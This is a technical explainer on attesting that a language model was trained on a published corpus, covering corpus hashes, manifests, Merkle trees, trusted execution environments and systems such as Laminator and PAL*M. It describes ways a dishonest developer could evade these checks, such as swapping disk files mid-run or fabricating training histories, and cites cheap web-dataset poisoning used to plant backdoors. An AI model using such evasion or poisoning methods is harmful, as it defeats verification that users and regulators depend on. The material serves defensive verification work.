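# Attesting that a model was trained on a published corpus: trusted hardware, receipts and verifier checks

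## The claim and the parts it rests on

A language model acquires its behaviour from a training corpus, a large collection of text. A training program reads the corpus while adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Many developers describe their corpus publicly, and a few release all of it, but outsiders have little way to confirm these descriptions because the finished weights contain no list of the training texts. One way to address this is training-data attestation, in which the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the corpus, trains the model on hardware that can sign a record of the program it ran, and gives that record to anyone who wants to check it.

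The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value of fixed length that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file of any size. The same bytes always give the same value, changing a single byte gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share a value. A reader who has both the corpus and its published hash can therefore check that they match by computing the hash once. Signed records rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed a given message and that the message has not changed since. A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, and much of the confusion about attested training comes from overlooking this distinction.

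### What the developer claims

Stated in full, the claim is that these weights are the output of this training program, run on the corpus whose hash the developer published. With H for the hash function, it comes to this:

- W = Train(D, K, A, C)
- H(D) = `h_corpus`
- H(W) = `h_base`

D is the corpus and W is the resulting weights. K is the tokeniser, which converts text into the numbered units (tokens) that a model reads. A is the model's architecture, and C is the training configuration, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) define proof of training in almost these terms in *PAL*M*, a system for producing evidence about large generative models. Their signed evidence contains a hash of each item and identifies the program that produced W from the others. The program needs as much scrutiny as the corpus, because one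 that read the published corpus and then a private file would pass any check of `h_corpus` alone.

Training on *exactly* this corpus means both that the run used no undeclared data and that it read the whole corpus. The first part matters most for security, because a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model into unwanted behaviour, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*. The second part is easy to get wrong without any bad faith. Donaghy and colleagues released a data mix of about 450 billion tokens with their 1.61-billion-parameter model, but trained it on only 400 billion, or 0.89 of each source. The run also skipped ten of its 80,957 weight updates after two abnormal batches. Donaghy and colleagues disclose all this, but a statement that the model had learned from the whole published mix would still be wrong about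 roughly one token in nine. The attested claim should therefore specify how much of the corpus the program read, and the configuration C is the natural place to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a text corpus in four files, or shards, D1 to D4. The developer tokenises the corpus, trains a small model on it, and then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of instructions and answers. The developer evaluates the fine-tuned model on a test set, then quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits to shrink the file, and releases the result. The names below stand for the hashes of the files.

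| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | shards D1, D2, D3, D4 | corpus hash `h_corpus` |
| Tokenise | corpus `h_corpus`, tokeniser `h_tok` | token file `h_tokens` |
| Train | `h_tokens`, architecture `h_arch`, configuration `h_config` | base weights `h_base` |
| Fine-tune | `h_base`, instruction set `h_instr` | tuned weights `h_tuned` |
| Evaluate | `h_tuned`, test set `h_test` | score file `h_score` |
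| Quantise | `h_tuned` | released weights `h_release` |

Chantasantitam and colleagues define a separate attestation for each kind of step that this table lists after publication: preprocessing, training, weight optimisation (fine-tuning and quantisation) and evaluation.

Even if the developer is honest, the example leaves room for mistakes. A user who downloads the model and hashes it gets `h_release`, which is not in the training run's record, so a quote for that run alone does not cover the downloaded file. The score is for `h_tuned`, not the released file. The instruction set is also outside the four shards, so "trained on exactly this corpus" is true of `h_base` but is true of the released model only if the developer also declares `h_instr`.

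### Weaker claims that look the same

Suppose the developer added an undeclared fifth shard, D5, to the training run. The full claim is then false, but several statements that readers easily mistake for it remain true.

By signing `h_corpus`, the developer commits to one particular collection of bytes and can't later substitute another without detection. But signing involves no training, so a developer could sign the hash of a corpus that no model was ever trained on.

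The developer may also have used a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of what it is running. Proving that the hardware is genuine doesn't establish which program ran there or on what data. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that whoever controls the host machine can load any virtual machine image, including one built to misreport its datasets. The hardware doesn't prevent this, but it records a hash of the image. Somebody must compare that hash with the one for the expected program to detect the deception.

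Lastly, a match between the downloaded file and the published `h_release` shows that nobody altered the weights between publication and download. The file would match whether or not the model was trained on D5.

### Why retraining and model cards fall short

A reader could test a training claim by repeating the training and comparing the results. For Open-1B, a small model by current standards, that would take 48 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs) running for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that checking by reproduction requires an impractical amount of work from the reader, when the trainer should bear the burden of proof.

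Having the money to repeat the training would not settle the matter, because an honest repetition usually ends in slightly different weights. Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. In a combined multiplication and addition, some hardware rounds once and other hardware rounds twice; Apple's GPUs discard numbers very close to zero that NVIDIA's keep by default; and different platforms generate different random sequences from the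 same seed. Training feeds the result of each step into the next, so these small differences spread through the weights.

A hash comparison then fails for honest and dishonest developers alike, because two weight files that differ in a single digit have unrelated hashes. A verifier who retrains the model and finds a mismatch can't tell whether the developer was honest. Accepting weights that are merely close could miss a few extra documents, since their effect might fit within the tolerance. Repeating an evaluation is also unreliable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

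Some developers have removed the variation, at least in part. The same paper cites DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier training system that is deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues use "deterministic" to mean that the same machine with the same software gives the same result, which helps only a verifier who has equivalent machines. They hold Open-1B to a stricter standard, under which training must produce identical bits on different kinds of hardware. This made training about five times slower than optimised conventional code on the same number of GPUs. Replaying the entire run on one machine is still infeasible, so they ask many independent auditors to replay individual steps. The old objection that training cannot be reproduced therefore still holds for most released models, but not for all of them.

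The other outside source is the developer's own paperwork. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, training data and test results; a datasheet does the same for a dataset. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) observe in *LAMINATOR* that the model's provider writes these documents and readers have to trust what it writes. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, partly addresses this by computing certain metrics on models that providers submit and signing the results. This works for figures that a third party can compute from the finished model, but it cannot show how the model was made, and it doesn't help with data that the provider may not disclose.

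The word "attestation" adds to the difficulty because it has more than one meaning. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for technical assurances about a system and, in a description taken from an AI governance vendor, for records that document a model's approved use or fulfil reporting duties. A company can hold the second kind of attestation without any hardware measurement.

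### How trusted hardware supports the claim

A TEE encrypts a program's data before writing it to memory and keeps other software on the machine from reading or changing it. Older designs such as Intel SGX protect a single application in what Intel calls an enclave. A confidential virtual machine, as with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole operating system, so a developer can run ordinary training software there with few changes. Vendors usually market this isolation for secrecy, and NVIDIA presents its version as protection for enterprise data and model weights. Attested training uses it to keep the developer from tampering with its own computation once it has begun, even though the developer controls the machine, its disks and the choice of what to run.

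Remote attestation is the procedure a TEE uses to prove to a distant party what it is running. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the procedure on Intel TDX roughly as follows.

1. Before a confidential virtual machine starts, a trusted component of the platform hashes its initial contents. The result is the launch measurement.
2. The other party sends a challenge, typically a nonce, which is an unpredictable number for one-time use.
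3. The program inside the virtual machine places the challenge, along with any hashes of its own, in a field called report data.
4. The processor combines the launch measurement and the report data in a report and adds a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that ordinary software cannot forge.
5. A special enclave checks that code and signs the contents. The signed statement is the quote.
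6. The verifier appraises the quote: it checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, looks for its own challenge, and compares the launch measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects for the agreed program.

None of these steps directly checks that training took place. That conclusion rests on an inference that Duddu and colleagues spell out for their own system. If the code behind a measurement produces quotes only after a specific computation, then a valid quote with that measurement shows that the computation took place. In the example, the verifier has to know that the program with the expected hash reads the shards, trains on them, and writes `h_corpus` and `h_base` into the report data only after it has finished. The hardware signature covers the program's identity, but everything about the data depends on the program's code, so someone must have read that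 code.

Large models train on GPUs, which are outside the processor's protected area unless the system is set up to include them. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each confidential-computing GPU at manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its own configuration. NVIDIA's attestation service compares this report and the measurements from the processor's TEE with a manifest of known-good values. In the design of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the virtual machine also sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and the resulting GPU token becomes part of the evidence. If the developer attaches an ordinary GPU instead, the verifier notices that the token is missing. The token establishes the state of the device. According to NVIDIA, the exchange typically happens once, at start-up, before the training program has read any records, so the token cannot show which shards the GPU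 processed afterwards.

All of this assumes that the hardware is sound. RAND repeats one vendor's description of enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, but Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus, from those their system is meant to withstand.

### Who checks, and when

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets out engineers' common vocabulary for the parties to such an exchange. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In the example, the attester is the training machine, the verifier might be an audit firm, and the relying party could be a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. The developer, who makes the claim and hands over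 the evidence, is the prover. It is best to distinguish the prover from the attester, because the scheme depends on the machine producing evidence that its operator cannot falsify.

A training machine with a GPU fits what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, in which a lead attester collects the other components' evidence and passes it on. In their description, the verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware's ability to sign evidence, and on a reference value provider to supply the expected hashes. Manufacturers fill both roles for chips and firmware. But if the developer supplies the reference value for the training program, and nobody independent has inspected the source code and rebuilt the image, the verifier is only checking that the program matches the developer's own claim about it.

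One organisation may hold several roles. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the verifier returns its signed result to the attester, which can show it to one relying party after another. The hospital then needs to trust the audit firm but does not have to interpret quotes itself.

In ordinary remote attestation, the verifier sends a challenge and the machine responds while it is running. But a regulator may open an inquiry, or a customer may consider a purchase, long after the developer has shut down the training machine and wiped its memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore require that evidence about machine learning work without any interaction with the verifier. In their protocol, an initiator requests the run, receives the quote and makes it available to others. Because the quote is digitally signed, any number of verifiers with the right public key can check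 it, including verifiers that did not exist at the time of the run.

A nonce is of little help to these later readers. It shows the party that chose it that the answer is recent, but a stranger cannot tell when that party chose it or whether the party was colluding with the developer. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that in many TEEs the only available clock sits outside the protected area, where the machine's operator can set it. They add that a machine may sign values long after generating them, as would happen in a run that hashes its first shard weeks before it produces a quote. A date that later readers can rely on must come from a source the developer does not control, such as a public log that records when the quote arrived.

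## Publishing a corpus hash that others can check

If an auditor has honest copies of the four shards but computes a value other than `h_corpus`, the auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the texts differ or the two parties turned the same text into different bytes. For example, if shard D1 contained only the word "hello", its SHA-256 hash would begin 2cf24dba. Many text editors add an invisible line-feed character at the end of a file, and with that extra byte the hash would begin 5891b5b5, though both parties could truthfully report that their file contains the word "hello".

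To prevent disputes over the corpus hash, the developer publishes a corpus manifest alongside it. The manifest lists the files or records with their hashes, order and encoding, and anyone who follows it should get the same corpus hash. Its rules define a canonical form, the exact bytes that every party must produce from a given text before hashing it.

### Choosing the bytes

The developer needs a hash of the raw text, `h_corpus`, and a hash of the tokens, `h_tokens`, plus a record of the tokenising step that connects them. People can read the raw text and search it for their own work, but the training program reads tokens. `h_corpus` alone doesn't identify the file the program read, because two parties who tokenise the same text can produce different files. For instance, one might mark the end of each document with a special token, or store each token number in four bytes where the other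 uses two.

The same text can be stored as different bytes, which gives it different hashes. The word "café" takes four bytes in the older Latin-1 encoding and five in UTF-8, or six if the software stored the é as a plain e followed by a combining accent, which UTF-8 also permits. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where Linux programs use one. In JSON, a common text format for named fields, two files with the same meaning can have unrelated hashes because their fields are in a different order. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, fixes the order of the fields in its own records and rounds model weights to eight decimal places before hashing.

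Two people who compress identical text with gzip may publish different hashes, because a gzip file can store the time of compression and the original file name. Hashing the uncompressed text is safer, although a hash of the compressed file is still useful for checking a download. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes specifications for signed records of where files come from, allows for both. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the compressed and uncompressed files as separate items and lists the compressed file as an ingredient of the uncompressed one.

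File boundaries and order matter too. If the developer joins the shards end to end and hashes them, moving the last document of D1 to the start of D2 leaves the hash unchanged. The ambiguity is worse with short fields, since "12" followed by "3" gives the same bytes as "1" followed by "23". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) avoids this in a system for AI audit records by fixing the order of the fields and writing lengths in a fixed number of bytes. Programs differ on whether `shard10` sorts before `shard2`, so "alphabetical order" is not a sufficient rule, and the manifest should list the files one by one in order.

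Duplicates call for an explicit decision. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, a very large public collection of links to captioned images. A party that removes repeats before hashing will not match one that keeps them. Repeats also affect training, because a model that reads a document three times tends to learn it more thoroughly, so the manifest should keep them and count them. (A multiset hash counts repeats while ignoring order, which suits a program that shuffles its data.)

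For the running example, a usable manifest could be short:

- **Hash function:** SHA-256 throughout.
- **Content:** raw text, uncompressed, in UTF-8, with accented letters stored as single characters and one line feed at the end of each line.
- **Records:** one document per record, repeats kept, each preceded by its length in bytes.
- **Files:** D1, D2, D3, D4, in that order, each with its size and hash.
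- **Version:** 1, with a note that any later change gets a new version and a new hash.

The first line matters because hash functions are not equally secure. One example in C2PA's guidance labels the hash of one model file as SHA-256 and that of another as SHA-1. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much fuller manifest, with sources, licences, filters, hashes of the preprocessing code and the rule for drawing batches. The manifest itself is then hashed, so that the developer cannot change the rules later to reinterpret the corpus.

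### One hash over everything, or a tree

The simplest corpus hash is a single hash of all the canonical bytes in order. Anyone who has the whole corpus can check it. But a reader who wants to check one document needs all the others too, and a mismatch doesn't show which document differs. Publishing a separate hash for each document solves both problems but makes a long list. A billion SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each take up 32 gigabytes.

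A Merkle tree keeps the published value short and still allows checks of single items. The developer hashes each item to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give a precise definition for Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that record website certificates. Applied to the four shards, with ‖ for joining bytes end to end and 0x00 and 0x01 for two fixed single bytes, it gives:

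- `L1 = H(0x00 ‖ D1)`, and likewise `L2`, `L3` and `L4`
- `N12 = H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)`
- `N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)`
- `h_corpus = H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)`

The two prefixes prevent an inner node from being passed off as a leaf. Without them, a dishonest party could create one 64-byte file containing only L1 and L2 joined together, and a second containing L3 and L4. These files would hash to N12 and N34, so a fake corpus of 128 bytes would have the same root as the real one. With the prefixes, the leaf for the first fake file is H(0x00 ‖ L1 ‖ L2), which does not equal N12.

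Suppose a reader has only D3 and the published root, and wants to confirm that D3 belongs to the corpus. The developer sends an inclusion proof consisting of L4 and N12, the hashes the reader lacks. The reader then computes the hashes upwards from D3 to the root.

1. Compute `L3 = H(0x00 ‖ D3)` from the reader's own copy.
2. Compute `N34 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)`, with L3 on the left because D3 is the third of four items.
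3. Compute `H(0x01 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)` and compare the result with `h_corpus`.

If the reader's copy differs from the committed shard by even one character, step 1 gives a different value, so the computed root is wrong too. The developer cannot fix this by sending different hashes, because finding hashes that produce the correct root would require breaking the hash function.

Each doubling of the corpus adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one record among a billion needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Checking a proof takes very little time. Beshane measured about four microseconds per proof in a tree of 100,000 audit records on an Apple M4 Pro processor.

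*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for signing the root of a hash tree over training data, notes that a plain list of hashes would be enough for a verifier who recomputes everything. A tree is useful when someone will see only part of the corpus. If each leaf covers a whole shard, a reader must obtain all of D3 to check one document in it. Most designs therefore make each record a leaf and include in the leaf anything else that must not change. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on audio classifiers, the leaf covers the record's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing one label changes the root. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, adds each item's position to its leaf.

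Two developers can also build different trees from the same leaves. When a level has an odd number of nodes, Beshane duplicates the last one, while Laurie and colleagues split the list at the largest power of two below its length and duplicate nothing. With three shards, the two rules give different roots. Duplication also gives D1, D2, D3 the same root as D1, D2, D3, D3, so a repeated shard could go unnoticed. Beshane prevents this by checking every proof against a signed count of the leaves. A manifest for a tree therefore needs two more lines, one for the tree rule and one for the number of leaves.

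### Publishing the hash before training

Once training is over, the developer knows the finished weights and may know which parts of the corpus will attract criticism. Suppose the model does well on a medical examination because the corpus included the questions and answers. A developer who has not yet published a hash can delete those pages, hash what remains and call it the training corpus. The developer can omit the undeclared shard D5 in the same way.

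A more determined developer could construct data to fit the weights, producing a false training history that ends with the real model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a verifier who receives the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. A dishonest developer who knows the weights at some point in training can compute artificial examples that push them in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by carefully reordering real examples. The developer can also choose starting weights that are already close to the final ones.

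Their defence makes the run depend on the whole dataset before the first update. The developer hashes every item, joins the hashes, adds a random number of its own and hashes the result to get a seed:

`s = H(H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ s_rand)`

Public procedures turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. To craft an example that steers the weights at step 5,000, the developer would need to know the weights at that step. But those depend on the order of the data, which depends on the seed, which depends on the example itself. Changing one bit of one item gives a new order unrelated to the old one. A verifier can recompute the seed from the item hashes alone, without seeing the data. The method needs the data in advance, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the training examples. When datasets arrive in stages, the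 developer can compute a new seed for each.

An early hash does not keep D5 out of the run, however. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can still mix in batches from a second dataset. Hardware that measures the data during training addresses that problem, and the early hash gives the verifier a fixed value to compare with the measurement. Such hardware also makes a training history much harder to invent, since every quote has to come from a real run. But the developer could still carry out ten attested runs on ten corpora and afterwards present whichever one suits the claim.

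A developer could use the same trick with the hashes themselves, publishing a hundred corpus hashes before training and later pointing to the convenient one. A rule that Liu and Sharma adopt for a related purpose would help. The verifier registers one attempt for each nonce, and a run that the developer abandons counts as a failure, which stops a trainer from retrying until the random checks happen to miss the cheating. For corpora, this would mean one registered hash per run, with every registration visible. The registration should cover more than the data. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a notary record the corpus commitment, the hash of the starting weights and the manifest hash before training begins. In *OVIG*, the model owner also publishes the number of steps and the training rules, so outside checkers can work out in advance which data belongs to which batch.

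As with a quote, the date has to come from an outside source. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing the root in a git repository, Certificate Transparency or a blockchain. Git is the weakest of the three because a repository's owner can set commit dates and, unless other people already hold copies, rewrite the history. A transparency log run by a third party is better evidence. But a timestamp of 1 March shows only that the corpus hash existed by then, and the training could have taken place in February. The training program can establish that publication came first by reading the log's signed timestamp when it starts and including it in its own record, because the developer could not have had that signature before the log issued it.

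### When the corpus stays private

Many developers will not release their corpus, for commercial reasons or because it contains personal or copyrighted material. A published root still binds them to one collection. A regulator who later receives the corpus in confidence can recompute the root to confirm that nobody has edited the data since publication. Choi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, in which the developer gives the verifier only hashes and supplies the full data on a secure computing cluster that both sides trust.

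Outsiders can check much less. A novelist who suspects that the corpus contains her book can hash her copy, but she has nothing to compare the result with, because the published root is a single value that depends on every record. She needs an inclusion proof, which only the developer can produce. If the developer declines, she learns nothing about whether the book is there. Her file must also match the developer's copy exactly, so a different edition, or the same text extracted from a PDF by different software, will fail.

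An ordinary Merkle tree cannot efficiently prove that a passage is absent from the corpus. Liu and Sharma address this by recording a fingerprint of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, which is 32 in their sample code. An outsider can then check whether training used a passage of at least that length, without an identical copy of the whole document. This weakens confidentiality, since anyone who can guess a passage can also check for it.

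Plain hashes have the same weakness wherever the contents are predictable. Beshane warns that a hash commitment does not keep a field confidential if the field has few possible values. Suppose a medical record consists of a known person's name, a date of birth and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 days, so there are 36.5 million possible records. A computer that tries a million hashes per second would find the match in under 40 seconds. Publishing only the root doesn't fully protect such records, because inclusion proofs disclose other leaves. In the example above, the proof for D3 contained L4, so the recipient could test guesses about D4 against it.

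To remove this weakness, the developer adds a random 32-byte value, called a salt, to each record before hashing. The leaf for record i becomes `H(0x00 ‖ salt_i ‖ record_i)`, so someone who guesses the record correctly can't confirm the guess without the salt. To prove that a record is in the corpus, the developer reveals its salt along with the inclusion proof. Each record needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let people test guesses about every other record. Storing a billion salts would take 32 gigabytes, but the developer can instead compute each one from a secret key and the record's number.

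Salting makes outsiders even more dependent on the developer, who now controls both the proof and the salt. It also conceals duplicates, since two copies of the same record have unrelated leaves. By contrast, Akgül and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. These let a developer prove that every example in a batch belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which examples it used.

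### When the corpus changes after publication

If the developer openly adds D5 to the published corpus, the tree rule of Laurie and colleagues gives the new root as `H(0x01 ‖ h_corpus ‖ L5)`. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with L5 to confirm that the first four shards are unchanged. This kind of check is called a consistency proof, and for a larger tree it needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels.

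Deletions are harder. After researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, its publisher removed 2,236 links and released the result as Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Even that small change gives the new corpus an entirely different hash. Nobody should be distributing the old corpus, so the public could no longer reproduce the corpus hash for a model trained on it. A Merkle tree partly solves this. The publisher deletes the record but keeps its leaf hash, so readers can still rebuild the old root from the remaining records, though they have to take the deleted record on trust. If the leaf was salted and the publisher destroys the salt, the leftover hash doesn't help anyone guess what the record was.

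LAION-5B is a list of web addresses, not a collection of images. Hashing the list fixes the addresses, but the content at those addresses continues to change. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the hashes released with LAION-5B cover the text of each address and caption but not the image. Two developers could therefore report the same hash and train on different images.

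When a domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and choose what later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied cost no more than $60 a year, and earlier work had shown that poisoning 0.01% of the data was often enough for an attack. Only two of the thirteen datasets listed in the paper supplied cryptographic hashes of the images, and nearly all the third-party download tools for those two did not check the hashes.

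Ordinary decay of web data does more damage to reproducibility than attackers do. *LEMoN* (2024), a study of mislabelled data, could download only 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in one part of the DataComp collection. In a test on 3 August 2026, only 36% of the HTML pages and 40% of the PDF files in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, could still be downloaded. Some of those files may have changed since they were first collected, so the share that would still reproduce the original hashes is at most this high and probably lower.

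A developer who trains on downloaded material should hash each file when downloading it and record the address, date and content hash in the manifest. Anyone who downloads the material later can then detect a substituted image. They will also reject images that the website has only resized or re-encoded, because those changes alter the hash too.

Content hashes stay useful only if somebody keeps the content. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a collection of copyright-free images, stores the images instead of linking to them. It also replaces images that it has to withdraw, so a claim about training on it has to specify the version. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog waste, discusses peer-to-peer storage in which the dataset's checksum serves as its address. A downloader uses the checksum both to request the data and to verify the download, which works as long as at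 least one participant keeps a copy.

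## Measuring the data as the training run reads it

A published corpus hash identifies the data the developer should have used, but the verifier also needs evidence of what the training program read. A quote from the start of the run does not provide that evidence, because the processor takes the launch measurement before the program opens any shards. If a developer runs the same image twice, once on D1 to D4 and once with the undeclared shard D5 added, both runs have the same launch measurement.

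*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), raises this objection to start-up attestation in general, because anything that enters a protected program after start-up can change what the program does. The data therefore has to be measured inside the TEE during the run.

### When the disk belongs to the prover

An obvious remedy is to have the program hash all four shards before training and report the result. But a TEE protects memory and not the disk, so a dishonest developer can get around this:

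1. The program reads D1 to D4 from the disk, hashes them and obtains `h_corpus`.
2. The developer's software outside the TEE replaces D3 with an altered file.
3. The program opens D3 again for training and receives the altered text.
4. The developer restores the original D3, and the program reports `h_corpus`.

The program has worked as designed, and anyone who inspects the disk afterwards will find the right file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The swap can be very brief because the host machine answers each read request separately and can return different bytes each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues see the same weakness in Atlas, an earlier system that hashes whole files.

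To close the gap, the program must copy the data into protected memory and use that one copy for both hashing and training. This is easy if the whole corpus fits in memory, but large corpora usually don't.

### Laminator: training inside an enclave

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator on Intel SGX. It runs ordinary Python training code in an enclave using Gramine, a software layer that provides the operating-system functions an unmodified program needs. The developer lists certain files as trusted, and Gramine includes their hashes in the enclave's measurement and checks each file when the program accesses it. Laminator protects its code and libraries this way. A developer could list the corpus too, but then each corpus would give the enclave a different measurement, and the verifier would need a new reference value for each one.

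Laminator replaces Python's function for opening files with one that reads an input file into enclave memory and hashes it in the same operation. Training can then use the copy in any order. A separate mechanism checks file hashes against a manifest, so one short measurement can represent a large directory without the enclave holding all of it in memory. At the end of the run, the enclave hashes the finished model and produces a signed record that ties the model to the hashes of the training data, architecture and training configuration.

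The extra work takes very little time. Duddu and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.32% for their smallest model, which has 12,290 parameters. That run took about 11 seconds, nearly all of it spent preparing the data; training took about one second. For the image and film-review models, the overhead was 0.01% or less. An earlier poster by the same group, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), reports that training a small image classifier took 514 seconds and producing the attestation took about five milliseconds.

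The percentages for the image and film-review models are low partly because their training was slow. The larger film-review model has only 1.97 million parameters, but five passes over 37,500 reviews took 3,564 minutes, or about 59 hours, on the processor. Hashing and signing added 0.12 seconds. The percentages also leave out any slowdown from SGX itself, because they compare hashing and signing with the rest of the same run inside the enclave.

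Laminator doesn't scale to large models because it trains on the processor alone. The largest model tested had 14.7 million parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has over 500 times as many. Duddu and colleagues left GPU support for later work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a proposal for training with verifiable privacy guarantees, also describes training large models entirely inside a processor's TEE as often impractical. In its design, the TEE keeps the model state and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, then recomputes a random selection of the results to catch errors.

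### PAL*M: hashing records as they leave the disk

Chantasantitam and colleagues introduced PAL*M in January 2026. It trains models in an Intel TDX virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. If the dataset fits in the virtual machine's memory, PAL*M loads it, hashes it once and keeps it there for the whole run. The host can't alter the data after that, so the hash remains valid however often the program reads a record.

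The test virtual machine had 128 GB of memory, but the Pile, a widely used text corpus, takes up more than 800 GB. Training libraries usually handle such corpora by memory mapping, which lets the program address the file as though it were in memory while the operating system fetches each part from disk when needed. Hugging Face's library does this by default. For memory-mapped datasets, PAL*M measures each record as the program reads it and adds the result to a running hash.

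Training programs shuffle their data, so PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which ignores the order of records but still counts repeats. In an ordinary running hash, each new value covers the latest record and the previous hash, so two honest runs that shuffle the same data differently would end with different values. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues introduced multiset hashes in 2003 in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*. The hash has a fixed length however large the collection is, and the work of adding a record doesn't depend on how many have already been added.

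PAL*M uses their multiplicative version:

`MSH(M) = product over all b of h(b)^(M_b), modulo q`

M is the collection of records, b is one record, and M_b is the number of times b occurs in M. The function h turns a record into a number, and q is a large prime. "Modulo q" means that the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by q, so the product stays smaller than q.

### A multiset hash by hand

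Suppose the corpus has three records, with hashes 7, 12 and 30, and let q be 101.

- **Order 7, 12, 30:** 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96.
- **Order 30, 7, 12:** 30 × 7 = 210, which leaves 8, and 8 × 12 = 96.
- **One record altered, so that its hash is 31 instead of 30:** 84 × 31 = 2,604, which leaves 79.

The training program needs to store only the running product, so its memory use doesn't grow with the corpus. A verifier who has the three records multiplies their hashes in any order and compares the result with the value from the run.

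A prime as small as 101 offers no security. Since 12 × 30 leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 101, a dishonest developer could replace those two records with others whose hashes are 1 and 57, and the product would still be 96. PAL*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which has about 617 digits. The method's security then rests on the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it at that size with ordinary computers.

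The product doesn't depend on the order of the records, so the host could swap two of them undetected, returning record 3 when the program asks for record 2 and later doing the reverse. This matters because the order of training examples can affect how a model behaves. PAL*M therefore hashes each record together with the index that the program requested, so a swapped record gives a hash that is not one of the factors in the expected product. Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha mention the same technique in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016), where they represent an ordered list as a set of position-item pairs.

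Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that this works as long as the multiset hash is secure. If the host got the program to accept a wrong record and the final value still matched, the pairs that the program read and the pairs in the real corpus would be two different collections with the same hash. A secure multiset hash makes it infeasible to find two such collections.

The proof covers which record the program received for each index, but not the order in which it requested them. Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In their model for datasets on disk, the program requests records in numerical order, and one result is that equal multiset hashes imply equal outputs. That result doesn't carry over to ordinary training, where two shuffles of the same corpus share a multiset hash but usually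 produce different weights. A verifier who cares about the order also needs to know how the program chose it. One way to fix the order in advance is to derive the shuffle from hashes of the data, as Choi and colleagues do.

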